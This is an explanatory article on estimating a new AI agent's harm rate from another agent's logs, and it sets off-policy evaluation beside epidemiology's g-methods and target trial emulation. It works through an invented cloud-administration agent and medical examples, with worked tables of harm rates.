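# Estimating a New AI Agent's Safety from Another Agent's Logs

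## The problem, its terms and a running example

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule would perform, using records that a different rule produced. Such a rule is called a policy, and it determines, usually with some randomness, which action an agent takes next given what it has seen so far. The logging policy produced the records, and the target policy is the one being evaluated. Epidemiologists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, mostly under other names, for treatments that doctors adjust as a patient's condition changes. The problem now arises for AI agents, which are language models and other systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as running commands or editing files. A developer must decide whether to release a new agent when the only real-world records come from an old one.

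The direct way to learn how often the new agent does harm is to run it on real tasks and count. But Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that live runs are expensive and may have irreversible side effects. A count of real harms also comes too late to help decide whether to risk them. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) describe the usual substitute in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*. It is the operational log of a similar system, either an older version of the agent or the human operators who did the work before it. Liu and colleagues also allow for logs that mix records from different models, prompts and agent versions, and they assume that the evaluator does not know the policy behind those records.

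Purpose-built tests provide only some of the evidence needed to estimate a new agent's safety. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, argues that most pre-release evaluations offer little evidence about how often misbehaviour will occur in use, because they cover too few situations, represent real traffic poorly, and are generally recognisable as tests. Another agent's logs contain real tasks in their real proportions, but they don't show how the new agent would handle them. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, find the same structure in other sciences. Chemists, for example, estimate how strongly a molecule binds from simulations of its unbound state, and climate scientists ask how warming has shifted a heat wave.

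### A cloud-administration agent

The running example is an invented agent that administers cloud accounts. Unlike with real data, we know the true answer because we made up all the numbers, so we can check every estimate against it. The harm we consider is deleting data that the customer still needs.

Each job involves two decisions. The agent first either works directly on the live account or does a dry run, which lists the changes without making them. A warning may then appear, for example that a storage volume is still in use. Next, the agent either proceeds alone or asks a human. The developer has logs of 10,000 jobs under the old policy and wants to release a new one, under which the agent more often skips the dry run and proceeds without asking.

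| Probability that | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| the agent works directly (otherwise a dry run) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| a warning appears after direct work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a warning appears after a dry run | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| the agent proceeds alone, no warning | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| the agent proceeds alone, after a warning | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The environment sets the warning probabilities, so they do not change with the policy. The chance of a harmful deletion depends only on whether a warning appeared and on the second action, so once those are fixed, it does not change with the policy either. The next table gives this chance and the expected counts in 10,000 jobs. The counts in actual logs would vary around the expected ones.

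| Warning and second action | Chance of harm | Old: jobs | Old: harms | New: jobs | New: harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, asks | 0.001 | 700 | 0.7 | 320 | 0.3 |
| No warning, proceeds | 0.002 | 6,300 | 12.6 | 6,080 | 12.2 |
| Warning, asks | 0.01 | 2,700 | 27.0 | 1,800 | 18.0 |
| Warning, proceeds | 0.10 | 300 | 30.0 | 1,800 | 180.0 |
| All | | 10,000 | 70.3 | 10,000 | 210.5 |

The old policy's harm rate is 0.70%. The new policy's true rate is 2.10%, three times as high, but the evaluator doesn't know this and can't see the two right-hand columns. The whole increase comes from one combination, proceeding alone after a warning, which makes up 3% of the logged jobs and would make up 18% of the new agent's. Harms in the other three rows fall slightly.

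An evaluator who applied the old rate to the new agent would therefore be wrong by a factor of three, even with flawless logs. Real models also differ from their predecessors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, an Alignment Forum post about the method, reports that some categories of misbehaviour changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5 in a study of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Splitting the logs by action is even more misleading. Asking a human halves the risk of harm when there is no warning and cuts it to a tenth when there is one. But the old agent asked mostly after warnings, so the jobs in which it asked were riskier to begin with. It asked in 3,400 jobs, with about 28 harms (0.81%), and proceeded alone in 6,600 jobs, with about 43 harms (0.65%). Asking therefore looks more dangerous than proceeding alone, which wrongly suggests that an agent that asks less often would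 be safer.

This problem is well known in medicine and social policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it in Fast Track, a trial of a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children, where a counsellor's assessment of each family set the number of home visits for the next semester. Families in greater need received more visits, so a comparison of heavily and lightly visited families mixes the difference in need with any effect of the visits. The warning is also both a reason for the agent's second action and partly a result of its first, just as a family's assessment determines later visits and is partly a result of earlier ones. Ordinary regression gives biased estimates in this situation, and Robins's g-methods were designed to handle it.

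### Policies, episodes and potential outcomes

An episode, also called a trajectory or rollout, is one complete run of contexts, actions and outcomes. In the example, it is one job. At each step the agent has a history *h*, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode, and the policy π gives the probability π(*a* | *h*) that it takes action *a* next. For a language-model agent, a new system prompt, a different set of tools or a stricter permission setting can change those probabilities, and the result is then a new policy even if the model's weights are the same.

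*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), the standard epidemiological textbook on the subject, defines a treatment strategy in nearly the same way, as a rule that assigns treatment at each time. It lists "plan", "policy", "protocol" and "regime" as synonyms. A strategy is dynamic if it responds to the patient's changing condition, e.g. "start treatment once the count of immune cells is low", and random if it assigns probabilities of treatment instead of a definite choice. Most strategies that epidemiologists compare are deterministic. Both cloud agents follow strategies that are dynamic and random. The theory allows for such strategies, but the medical examples seldom include them.

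A potential outcome is the outcome an episode would have had under a given sequence of actions, whether or not the agent took them. Hernán and Robins illustrate the idea with Zeus, a patient who dies five days after a heart transplant but would have lived without one. Both are potential outcomes, but only the death can be observed. Each cloud job has four potential outcomes, one for each combination of a first action (direct work or dry run) and a second (proceed or ask). *Y* is 1 if there is a harmful deletion and 0 if there is none, and *Y*^*a* is the outcome under the action sequence *a*. For each job, the log contains only one of the four values.

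*Y*^π denotes the outcome if policy π had made every choice in the episode, so its second choice would respond to whatever followed its own first choice. On a job where the old agent did a dry run and saw no warning, the new agent might have worked directly, met a warning and proceeded anyway. Keeping the logged warnings and replacing only the final decision is therefore not enough.

The harm rate of π is Pr(*Y*^π = 1), the share of episodes that would end in the defined harm if π were in charge. A simple count in the logs estimates this rate for the old policy, but Liu and colleagues call the same count "severely biased" for the new one. The harm rate describes a population of jobs. A release decision usually doesn't require knowing whether one particular logged job would have ended in a deletion under the new agent. Rawat notes that answering that question requires a fully specified model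 of how each outcome comes about.

### Three conditions

Under three conditions, the distribution of the logged data is compatible with only one value of the new policy's harm rate. Statisticians then say that the rate is identified. If a condition fails, several values may fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not show which is correct.

Consistency is the condition that the logged outcome equals the outcome the same actions would produce if the target policy took them. In symbols, *Y* = *Y*^*a* whenever the logged actions were *a*. If the old agent listed the affected volumes when it asked humans, and the new one asks only "OK to continue?", the logged results of asking belong to a different action. Hernán and Robins split the condition in two. The analyst must define the action precisely enough and find that version of it in the data. In their hypothetical example,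 the action is a heart transplant by a surgeon who has done at least ten in five years, but the data cover only surgeons who have done between five and nine. The action is clearly defined but absent from the data, unless the analyst is willing to assume that the extra experience makes no difference. Some vagueness is harmless, such as not specifying whether a patient should jog clockwise around a park, and expert agreement settles how much. That judgement looks harder for agents whose actions are free text, since two agents will rarely write the same message.

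Along with consistency, Rawat lists the related requirement that one episode's actions do not alter another's outcome. Several agents working in the same cloud account could easily violate this requirement.

The second condition, sequential exchangeability, requires the logged action at every step *t* to be independent of the potential outcomes *Y*^*a*, conditional on the recorded history at *t*. It fails if human operators took over some of the old agent's jobs and asked a colleague whenever they knew that a volume held the only backup, but the log has no field for backups. Off-policy researchers often call the condition sequential ignorability, and *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) describes it as the canonical assumption for learning from fixed datasets.

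Nobody can verify exchangeability from the logs, because the check would need the outcomes of actions that the agent did not take. It holds by design in what Hernán and Robins call a sequentially randomized experiment, where investigators assign treatment at random at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded past. An AI agent can come close to this. If the log contains the model's entire input, and the model then sampled its action at random, nothing else could have influenced the choice. Few hospital records include everything that influenced a treatment decision. Still, Rawat warns that known logging probabilities do not establish exchangeability on their own. The history available to the evaluator must also contain everything that affected both the choices and the later outcomes. If any of it is missing, there is hidden confounding.

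Positivity, also known as overlap or coverage, is the condition that the logging policy sometimes takes every action the target policy may take, in every situation the target policy may reach. Formally, π_new(*a* | *h*) > 0 must imply π_old(*a* | *h*) > 0 for every history *h* that the new policy can reach. If the old cloud agent had always asked a human after a warning, its logs would contain no cases of proceeding after one, and so no evidence about the new agent's most dangerous habit. Gaps in the logs do not matter in situations the new policy never reaches. Li and colleagues use the term "audit blind spots" for regions that the target policy visits often and the logging policy covers poorly. They note that if the old policy never enters such a region, more logs from that policy cannot fill the gap. Positivity holds in the example, but most of the estimate depends on about 300 jobs.

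Unlike exchangeability, positivity can be partly checked in the data, but researchers often don't check it or even mention it. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 studies of treatments that vary over time. Of these, 54 mentioned exchangeability, 25 mentioned positivity and nine mentioned consistency. Only seven mentioned all three. Studies that used reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a policy from rewards, omitted these assumptions more often than studies that used g-methods.

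### Two vocabularies for one problem

Rawat's account of the two traditions suggests a reason for that difference. Reinforcement-learning researchers have mostly worked with simulators, where they can try any action and generate millions of episodes from the policy they are studying. Their main limit is computing power. Econometricians and epidemiologists usually receive data in which somebody else chose the actions for reasons of their own, so they first have to ask what the data can show at all. An evaluator with a fixed set of agent logs has the same problem, though probably with tools and terms from reinforcement learning.

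Smit and colleagues argue that the two fields perform the same causal task and rely on the same assumptions, and that they look like separate disciplines partly because they use different language. The main terms correspond as follows.

| Epidemiology | Off-policy evaluation | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan | Policy | Exact, if the policy can use the full recorded history |
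| Propensity | Logging probability | The same number, given the same history |
| G-formula | Model-based evaluation | Same target, but the fitted models can differ |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Importance sampling | Same use of probability ratios, though epidemiologists often go on to fit a further model |
| Positivity | Coverage | Same condition, for a given target policy and a given definition of the history |

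The g-formula predicts, step by step, what would follow from the new policy's actions. Weighting counts a logged episode more heavily the more typical it is of the new policy. *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems* (2022) treats the two names in the weighting row as labels for one method. Rawat does not consider the methods an exact match, because epidemiologists typically use the weights to fit a marginal structural model, a model of the average potential outcome as a function of the treatment plan.

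"State" is the term most likely to cause confusion. Reinforcement learning commonly assumes a Markov decision process, in which a compact state contains everything needed to predict what happens next. A causal history must also contain the common causes of the agent's choices and the later outcomes. A log that summarises each step may be adequate for prediction but omit the detail that made the old agent cautious. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore warns against treating the Markov assumption as proof that confounding is gone. It also advises using agreement between different estimators as a diagnostic, while still examining the assumptions they share. In the cloud example, if human operators had stepped in on the riskiest jobs and the logs did not record it, estimates from the g-formula and from weighting could match to the second decimal and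 both be far too low.

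## Stating the safety question as a trial

The question "How safe is the new agent?" doesn't specify which jobs count, when the count starts or what qualifies as harm. Hernán and Robins recommend settling these details by target trial emulation. The analyst first writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question (the target trial), then describes how existing data can imitate each part. For the cloud agent, the trial would randomly assign each incoming job to the old or the new policy. The developer can't run this trial before release but can write its protocol.

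| Component | The trial | Its imitation with the old agent's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | All jobs that customers submit in a given month | The same rule, using only facts known at submission |
| Policies | The old and new agents, each with a fixed model, prompt, tools and permissions | The old agent's logged actions, and the new agent's probabilities of taking them |
| Assignment | A coin toss for each job | No coin toss, so the analysis relies on sequential exchangeability |
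| Follow-up | From submission until, say, 30 days after the job ends | The same period |
| Outcome | Deletion of data that the customer still needs | The same definition, applied to account records and complaints |
| Contrast | The new harm rate minus the old (here 2.10% − 0.70% = 1.40 points) | The same |
| Analysis | A comparison of two proportions | Adjustment for the recorded history at every step |

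The logs contain no jobs assigned to the new policy, but a comparison may still be possible. Hernán and Robins point out that an analyst could delete the assignments from a real trial's dataset and still estimate what would have happened under full adherence to a strategy, provided that the data include enough of the confounders. The estimate requires episodes whose actions fit the strategy, regardless of which policy they were assigned to. The cloud logs contain such episodes because positivity holds in the example.

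The protocol must also specify whether the contrast concerns assignment to a policy or actual use of it. Trialists call the effect of assignment the intention-to-treat effect, and the effect under full adherence the per-protocol effect. Hernán and Robins warn against judging safety by the intention-to-treat effect, because a harmful drug can look safe if many patients stop taking it. Suppose that servers are often busy and half of the new agent's jobs go, at random, to the old one. The harm rate among jobs assigned to the new agent would then be 1.40%, and the apparent increase would be half the true one. (If a router chose which jobs to divert by their difficulty, it would also introduce confounding, which a later section covers.)

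Medicine has had a reporting standard for such studies since 2025. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues) presents the 21-item TARGET checklist, which sets each component of the trial beside its counterpart in the data, much as the table above does. Investigators must also state their identifying assumptions, report how many people they excluded and why, describe missing data, and report every sensitivity analysis. Cashin and colleagues advise against the phrase "emulated trial", since readers may take it to mean that the study was randomised. The journal PLOS Medicine now asks new submissions to follow the checklist (Lumbard 2025, *Raising the bar for causal inference*). Reporting was often incomplete in the 79 intensive-care studies that Smit and colleagues reviewed. Only 30 fully reported all five of the trial components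 they looked for, and 33 gave an incomplete analysis plan or none.

Following TARGET, a reporting guideline, does not make a study unbiased. TARGET covers trials with parallel groups and adjustment for confounders present at the start, but an agent study also has to report on confounders that appear partway through an episode, such as the cloud agent's warning. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (Vart, 2026) argues that "emulation" is the wrong word because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. The point about random assignment applies more strongly to logs of human operators than to those of a fully logged AI agent.

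### Time zero and immortal time

Time zero is when follow-up starts. A job must meet the eligibility rules at that moment, and only later harms count. For a cloud job, the natural time zero is submission. A long-running assistant has no single natural time zero, since a new model could take over at any point in a session. For patients who are eligible repeatedly, Hernán and Robins suggest treating each eligible moment as the start of a separate trial and pooling the results, with confidence intervals that account for the same person appearing several times.

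Analysts make serious errors when they classify episodes by something that happens after time zero. Suppose a developer asks whether posting a progress report halfway through a long job prevents harmful deletions. Of 10,000 long jobs, 200 end in a harmful deletion before the midpoint. The agent posts a report in a random half of the remaining 9,800. The report has no effect, and 2% of the jobs in each half later end in harm.

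| Class of job | Jobs | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report posted | 4,900 | 98 | 2.0% |
| No report posted | 5,100 | 298 | 5.8% |

The useless report appears to cut harm by two-thirds. All 200 early deletions are counted as "no report", because a job had to get through its first half unharmed before the agent could post a report. That first half is immortal time, which *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) defines as a period in the analysis when the outcome cannot occur because of the study's design.

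One remedy is to clone, censor and weight. The analyst makes two copies of every job, assigns one to "always report" and the other to "never report", and drops a copy at the midpoint if the job departs from its assigned strategy. Both strategies now include the 200 early deletions. Each strategy has 4,900 copies left after the midpoint, and each of these counts twice, once for itself and once for a dropped copy. This adds 196 harms to the 200 early deletions, so both harm rates come to 3.96%, the correct answer.

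Immortal time has biased real studies by similar amounts. Hansford and colleagues describe an analysis of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer where a design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, suggesting a large benefit. Emulating the design of an actual trial gave 1.12, which was compatible with that trial's result. They also cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies, more than three-quarters of which had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero. In agent logs, filters that seem harmless, such as "completed episodes only" or "episodes with at least ten steps", could cause the same error.

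Using logs that start too late causes a related bias. Customers who lost data in the old agent's first weeks may have left, so logs from its second year over-represent the customers it suits. Hansford and colleagues give a medical parallel. Women already taking hormone therapy seemed to have less heart disease than non-users, but a later trial found more heart disease among women assigned to start the therapy. When researchers reanalysed the observational data from when women started therapy, they also found a higher risk.

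### What counts as one action

In the cloud example, an action is a decision such as "proceed", but a real log contains text, and the analyst must choose how much of it counts as one action. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, distinguishes two levels. At the token level, each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and all the preceding text is the state. At the sequence level, a complete response is one action, so a task with ten responses has a horizon of ten steps instead of several thousand. The analyst can also treat only tool calls, the commands that the software executes, as actions.

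Treating each response, rather than each token, as one step shortens the horizon but leaves an episode's importance weight unchanged. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines a response's probability ratio, its probability under the new model divided by that under the old, as the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 200 tokens is 2% more probable under the new model, the response's ratio is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. *The Replay Gap* (2026), a study of switching models in the middle of an agent's task, notes that multiplying ratios over 50 steps makes the effective sample size collapse, and that the old model gives almost no probability to most of the texts a new model would write.

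Weighting each token separately avoids the long product but estimates a different quantity. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that token weights correct the choice at each logged history, but the histories are still those the old policy reached. In the cloud example, correcting each second action separately would give the right behaviour after warnings but keep the old agent's 30% share of jobs with warnings instead of the new agent's 36%. The estimate would be 1.79%, against a true rate of 2.10%.

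Treating the tool call as the action can produce much steadier ratios. Suppose that after a warning the old agent writes a long justification and proceeds with probability 0.09, or writes a short one and proceeds with probability 0.01. For the new agent, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.40. The ratios for the two texts are then 1.1 and 40, so the 30 or so jobs with short justifications, out of 300 relevant jobs, would dominate the estimate. If we add the probabilities for the two texts, the old agent proceeds with probability 0.10 and the new agent with probability 0.50, as in the running example, and every such job has a ratio of 5. This pooling is valid only if the wording affects users and other systems only through the call. If earlier text stays in the model's context, the probabilities of later calls must also be averaged over that text.

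In practice nobody can compute that sum exactly. Liu and colleagues note that it includes every possible output that leads to the executed action, and a language model has too many to list. For the estimators that needed probabilities, they scored a standard version of the command's text and treated the resulting ratios as proxies. Their logged agent also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so its true action probabilities were 0 or 1, whatever likelihoods the model computed. An evaluator who wants usable propensities should log the sampling settings as well as the model version.

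The unit can also be too coarse. If the analyst treats a whole job as one action, the warning falls inside it, and the analyst can no longer adjust for the warning before the second decision. Hernán and Robins similarly note that weekly records bias an analysis if treatments and the reasons for them change several times a week.

### Who labels harm

The protocol has to name who or what decides whether harm occurred. When harms are rare, agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the extreme case of two graders that pass everything and so agree 100% of the time. On the cloud logs, such a grader would judge 99.3% of the jobs correctly but find none of the harms. False alarms can be just as serious a problem. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless jobs would add about 99 false harms to the 70 real ones.

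The chance of detecting a harm must not depend on the agent's action either. A human whom the agent consulted may notice and report a bad deletion, while one the agent made without consulting anyone goes unreported until a customer looks for the data. The labels would then miss the kind of harm that the new agent causes more often. Graders can reduce this risk by checking the state of every account in the same way at the end of follow-up.

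### Episodes that stop early

Some logged episodes end early because a filter blocks a command, a human takes over or the user loses patience. Whether their outcomes are missing depends on the protocol. If the same filter will run alongside the new agent, a blocked deletion is a deletion that didn't happen, and the outcome is known. Hernán and Robins reason similarly that patients who stop a drug because of toxicity are still following a strategy that includes stopping for that reason. But if the developer plans to remove the filter, or wants the harm rate with no interruptions, the interrupted episodes are censored, meaning that their outcomes under the protocol are missing.

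Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights let similar episodes that continued stand in for those that stopped. Let *C*ₖ be 0 if an episode is still running at step *k* and 1 if it has stopped early. Each uninterrupted episode receives the weight

∏ₖ 1 / Pr(*C*ₖ = 0 | *C*ₖ₋₁ = 0, recorded history).

Suppose users cancel a random third of the old agent's jobs with warnings, as soon as the warning appears. Of the 3,000 jobs with warnings, 2,000 remain, with 38 harms instead of 57. If the analyst ignores the cancelled jobs, the harm rate is 51.3 in 9,000, or 0.57%. Each job with a warning had a two-thirds chance of continuing, so the analyst gives each remaining one a weight of 1.5. This restores the 57 harms and the correct rate of 0.70%. To estimate the new agent's harm rate, the analyst multiplies these weights by the importance weights for its actions.

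The method fails if people stop episodes for unrecorded reasons that also predict harm. Suppose users cancel the same number of jobs but, by watching closely, catch every job with a warning that was about to end in a harmful deletion. No harms remain among the jobs with warnings, so multiplying by 1.5 still gives zero, and the estimate falls to 0.13%. Weighting also fails if a filter stops every episode of some kind, because no similar episode continues and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Filters with fixed rules will often do this.

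### When the same actions have different results

Consistency, the condition that logged actions would produce the same outcomes if the new agent took them, can fail even if the tasks stay the same. Users may behave differently because they know which agent they have. Hernán and Robins describe a vaccine trial in which people who know they are in the vaccine group become less careful about infection, so their assignment affects the outcome in a way that doesn't depend on the vaccine itself. Similarly, customers who hear that the new cloud agent is more capable may approve its requests without reading them. Having the agent ask a human for approval would then protect less data than it did in the logs. Other companies' systems may also allow or block an agent based on its name.

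One label in the log can also cover several versions of an action. Hernán and Robins imagine two randomised trials of the same operation with identical protocols. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies, while in the other, surgeons are assigned without regard to risk and many patients die. The label "proceed" could cover a similar difference. Suppose that when the old agent proceeded after a warning, it first saved a recoverable copy in 80% of jobs, with a 5% chance of harm, and saved no copy in the other 20%, with a 30% chance. The average is the 10% in the running example. If the new agent never saves copies, its overall harm rate is about 5.7%, but an analysis that uses only the label "proceed" would still give 2.10%. Logging the full command and its arguments would expose the problem.

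The software around the agent changes too. If the cloud provider has since added a recycle bin that keeps deleted volumes for a week, the same command now does less harm, and an analyst who relies on old logs will overestimate the danger. The analyst can discard the logs from before the change, but that leaves fewer harms to learn from.

Finally, agents that share resources can affect one another's outcomes, which epidemiologists call interference. Hernán and Robins note that one person's potential outcome is then undefined until the analyst specifies the others' treatment. Jarmak describes how retries after a failure compete with new work for the same limited service, adding load when capacity has already fallen. A new agent that retries more often might be harmless when it handles 1% of jobs but cause failures when it handles all of them. The old agent's logs cover neither situation. The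 protocol should therefore state how widely the new policy will run, and may need to treat a whole account or server as the unit instead of a single job.

### A different mix of tasks

A change in the mix of tasks is a separate problem from a failure of consistency. The same action in the same situation still has the same results, but some situations become more or less common. Suppose the developer offers the cloud agent to customers with busier accounts, where warnings appear twice as often. The new agent's harm rate rises from 2.1% to 4.0%, although the chance of harm from each action in each situation stays as it was in the running example. If the logs include enough jobs from busy accounts and identify them, the analyst can reweight the logged jobs to match the expected mix. The trial's eligibility rule should describe the tasks expected after release.

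Reweighting cannot account for tasks missing from the logs. Customers who learned that the old agent handled database migrations badly would have stopped submitting them or never started. A more capable agent may attract these jobs within days of release, along with new requests from malicious users. A later section covers how far traffic shifted between releases at OpenAI. The evaluator can either limit the stated harm rate to the kinds of task in the logs or gather evidence on the missing ones elsewhere, for example by writing test migrations and running them in a copy of the environment.

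## Predicting outcomes under the new policy: the g-formula

In the cloud agent's logs, proceeding alone looks safer than asking a human (0.65% harm against 0.81%), because the agent asked mostly after warnings. Comparing only jobs that had a warning corrects this for the second action and shows that proceeding alone after a warning is ten times as risky as asking.

The same repair fails for the first action. Of the jobs that began with direct work, 0.87% ended in harm, against 0.53% of those that began with a dry run. The rates differ because direct work leads to a warning twice as often. The difference disappears once the analyst sorts the jobs by warning and second action, since the chance of harm within each group is the same whichever way the job began. An analyst who adjusted for warnings this way would wrongly conclude that dry runs do not reduce harm.

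### A confounder that is also an effect

Epidemiologists call this situation treatment-confounder feedback. An earlier action changes a variable that then influences both the later action and the outcome. A regression gives the wrong answer whether it includes that variable or leaves it out. We can see the size of the error by comparing two simple policies, "always work directly and proceed" and "always do a dry run and ask", whose true harm rates are 4.12% and 0.28% respectively.

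| Analysis of the old logs | Difference in harm rate |
|---|---|
| Compare jobs with these actions, ignoring warnings | 0.15 points |
| Compare them separately with and without a warning, then average | 2.77 points |
| Truth | 3.84 points |

The top row leaves out most of the danger because the old agent rarely proceeded after a warning. The middle row uses the same 30% share of warnings for both policies, although direct work would lead to warnings 40% of the time and dry runs 20% of the time.

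Adjustment can also create an effect where there is none. A warning that appears despite a dry run suggests a riskier account than one that appears after direct work. If the log doesn't record how risky the account is, then among jobs with warnings, those with a dry run will tend to involve riskier accounts, and the dry run will look harmful. Hernán and Robins show this with an invented trial of 32,000 people with HIV, in which treatment has no effect on anyone. Investigators randomise treatment twice, and the second time they are more likely to treat people with a low CD4 count, a measure of immune cells. A direct comparison of people treated twice with people never treated gives a difference of −13.3 in a health score. Within each level of CD4 count the difference is −8, so no weighted average of the two levels can give the correct answer, zero. Regression fails for the same reason, even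 though the data are sufficient to calculate the true effect.

A well-known drug study shows how much the choice of method can change a conclusion. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, followed 2,178 HIV-positive men, of whom 1,296 started zidovudine and 750 died. CD4 count predicted both death and who would start the drug, and the drug affected later counts. The table gives the death rate on the drug divided by the rate off it.

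| Adjustment | Mortality rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Health at the start of follow-up | 2.3 | 1.9–2.8 |
| Current health, added to an ordinary regression | 0.4 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Current health, through a marginal structural model | 0.7 | 0.6–1.0 |

In the top two rows, the drug appears to increase the risk of death. In the third, it appears to have a large benefit, but Hernán and colleagues warn that this result has no causal interpretation, because earlier treatment had already changed the health measures in the regression. Their own estimate is 0.7, a moderate benefit. For this estimate, they assume that the recorded measurements cover everything that influenced both treatment and death. They expect this assumption never to hold exactly.

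### One table, three answers

Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, in *An Introduction to G Methods*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A million invented patients may receive HIV treatment at two times. Doctors measure viral load just before the second decision and CD4 count at the end. The question is how much higher the average CD4 count would be if everyone took treatment both times than if nobody ever did. These are the patients who followed one of those two plans:

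| Treatment | Viral load | Mean CD4 count | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Low | 87.29 | 209,271 |
| Never | High | 119.65 | 60,654 |
| Both times | Low | 130.18 | 60,789 |
| Both times | High | 162.83 | 210,527 |

(High viral load goes with a high CD4 count here, which is medically backwards but doesn't affect the arithmetic.)

The crude difference of 60.9 is too large because 78% of the patients treated twice had a high viral load, compared with 22% of those never treated. Part of that gap in viral load exists only because doctors preferred to treat patients with a high load at the second decision. Adjusting for viral load in a regression gives 42.6, close to the differences of about 43 within each viral load level. This estimate is too small because the first treatment changed viral load, and the regression removes the part of the difference that is associated with that change.

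The correct shares of high viral load depend only on the first treatment decision. Of everyone untreated at that decision, 39% had a high load, and of everyone treated, 61% did. The average under "never treat" is therefore 0.61 × 87.29 + 0.39 × 119.65, or about 100. Under "always treat" it is 0.39 × 130.18 + 0.61 × 162.83, or about 150, so the effect is 50.

Naimi and colleagues get 50.0 from all three g-methods. The first is the g-formula, used above, and the second is weighting, covered in the next section. The third, g-estimation, finds the effect size that, once subtracted from the outcomes, leaves them unrelated to treatment among patients with the same history. The agreement adds no evidence for 50.0 because, as Hernán and Robins point out, the g-formula and weighting always give identical numbers when the analyst simply tabulates the data.

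### Deriving the formula

Every job in the cloud logs follows a path: a first action *a*₀, a warning or none (*l*), a second action *a*₁ and an outcome *y*. The probability of a path under the old policy is a product of four factors in the order in which things happen:

π_old(*a*₀) × p(*l* | *a*₀) × π_old(*a*₁ | *a*₀, *l*) × p(*y* | *a*₀, *l*, *a*₁).

The agent determines the factors written π, and the environment determines those written p. A new agent changes only the π factors, so the evaluator replaces them and adds up all the paths that end in harm:

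Pr(*Y*^π = 1) = Σ π_new(*a*₀) p(*l* | *a*₀) π_new(*a*₁ | *a*₀, *l*) Pr(*Y* = 1 | *a*₀, *l*, *a*₁).

This is the g-formula, which Robins introduced in 1986. Each further step in an episode adds one π factor and one p factor. Consistency and sequential exchangeability justify using the logged p factors for the new agent, and positivity ensures that the logs contain jobs from which to calculate them.

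For the cloud agent, the calculation has four steps.

1. Count warnings in the logs. They followed 2,000 of 5,000 jobs with direct work (0.4) and 1,000 of 5,000 dry runs (0.2).
2. Apply the new policy's first choice. It works directly with probability 0.8, so warnings appear in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36 of its jobs.
3. Apply its second choice. After a warning, the chance of harm is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055. With no warning, it is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00195.
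4. Combine them: 0.36 × 0.055 + 0.64 × 0.00195 = 0.0210, or 2.10%.

This is the true rate, obtained without running the new agent on any live jobs. Putting the old policy's probabilities into the same formula should return the old harm rate, and it does (0.70%). The evaluator should always run this check, because a mismatch means that part of the calculation is wrong.

The result also depends on what the evaluator includes in the history. Suppose the log had no field for warnings, and the evaluator knew only how often the new agent proceeds on average after direct work (77%) and after a dry run (86%). The formula would then give 0.80%.

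When episodes have many steps, there are too many possible paths to add up. Hernán and Robins describe an equivalent procedure that uses simulation. The evaluator draws an action from the new policy, draws the environment's response from a model fitted to the logs, and repeats this until the episode ends. The share of simulated episodes that end in harm estimates the harm rate.

### Working backwards from the outcome

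The same sum can be calculated from the end of the episode to the start. Let *Q*(*h*, *a*) be the chance of eventual harm if the agent takes action *a* after history *h* and the new policy makes every later choice. Averaging over the new policy's next action gives the value of the history:

*V*(*h*) = Σ π_new(*a* | *h*) *Q*(*h*, *a*).

At the last decision, *Q*(*h*, *a*) is the share of logged cases with history *h* and action *a* that were followed by harm. At any earlier decision, it is the average of *V* over the histories that followed *h* and *a* in the logs.

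| Point in the job | Calculation | Chance of harm under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| After a warning | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% | 5.5% |
| After no warning | 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 0.1% | 0.195% |
| After direct work | 0.4 × 5.5% + 0.6 × 0.195% | 2.317% |
| After a dry run | 0.2 × 5.5% + 0.8 × 0.195% | 1.256% |
| Start | 0.8 × 2.317% + 0.2 × 1.256% | 2.10% |

The backward version predicts only one number at each step, the chance of eventual harm. It therefore doesn't need a full model of what the environment will do next, which would be hard to build when the next observation is a web page. Epidemiologists call the method iterative conditional expectation. In 2000, Hernán and colleagues thought it was rarely usable because the models fitted at successive steps are often inconsistent with one another.

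Fitted Q evaluation is a close counterpart from reinforcement learning. The analyst trains a model, often a neural network, to predict *Q* from logged steps. The training target for each step is that step's reward plus the model's current estimate of *V* at the next step. The analyst repeats the training until the predictions stabilize. If the reward is 1 for a harmful deletion and 0 otherwise, *Q* is the chance of harm.

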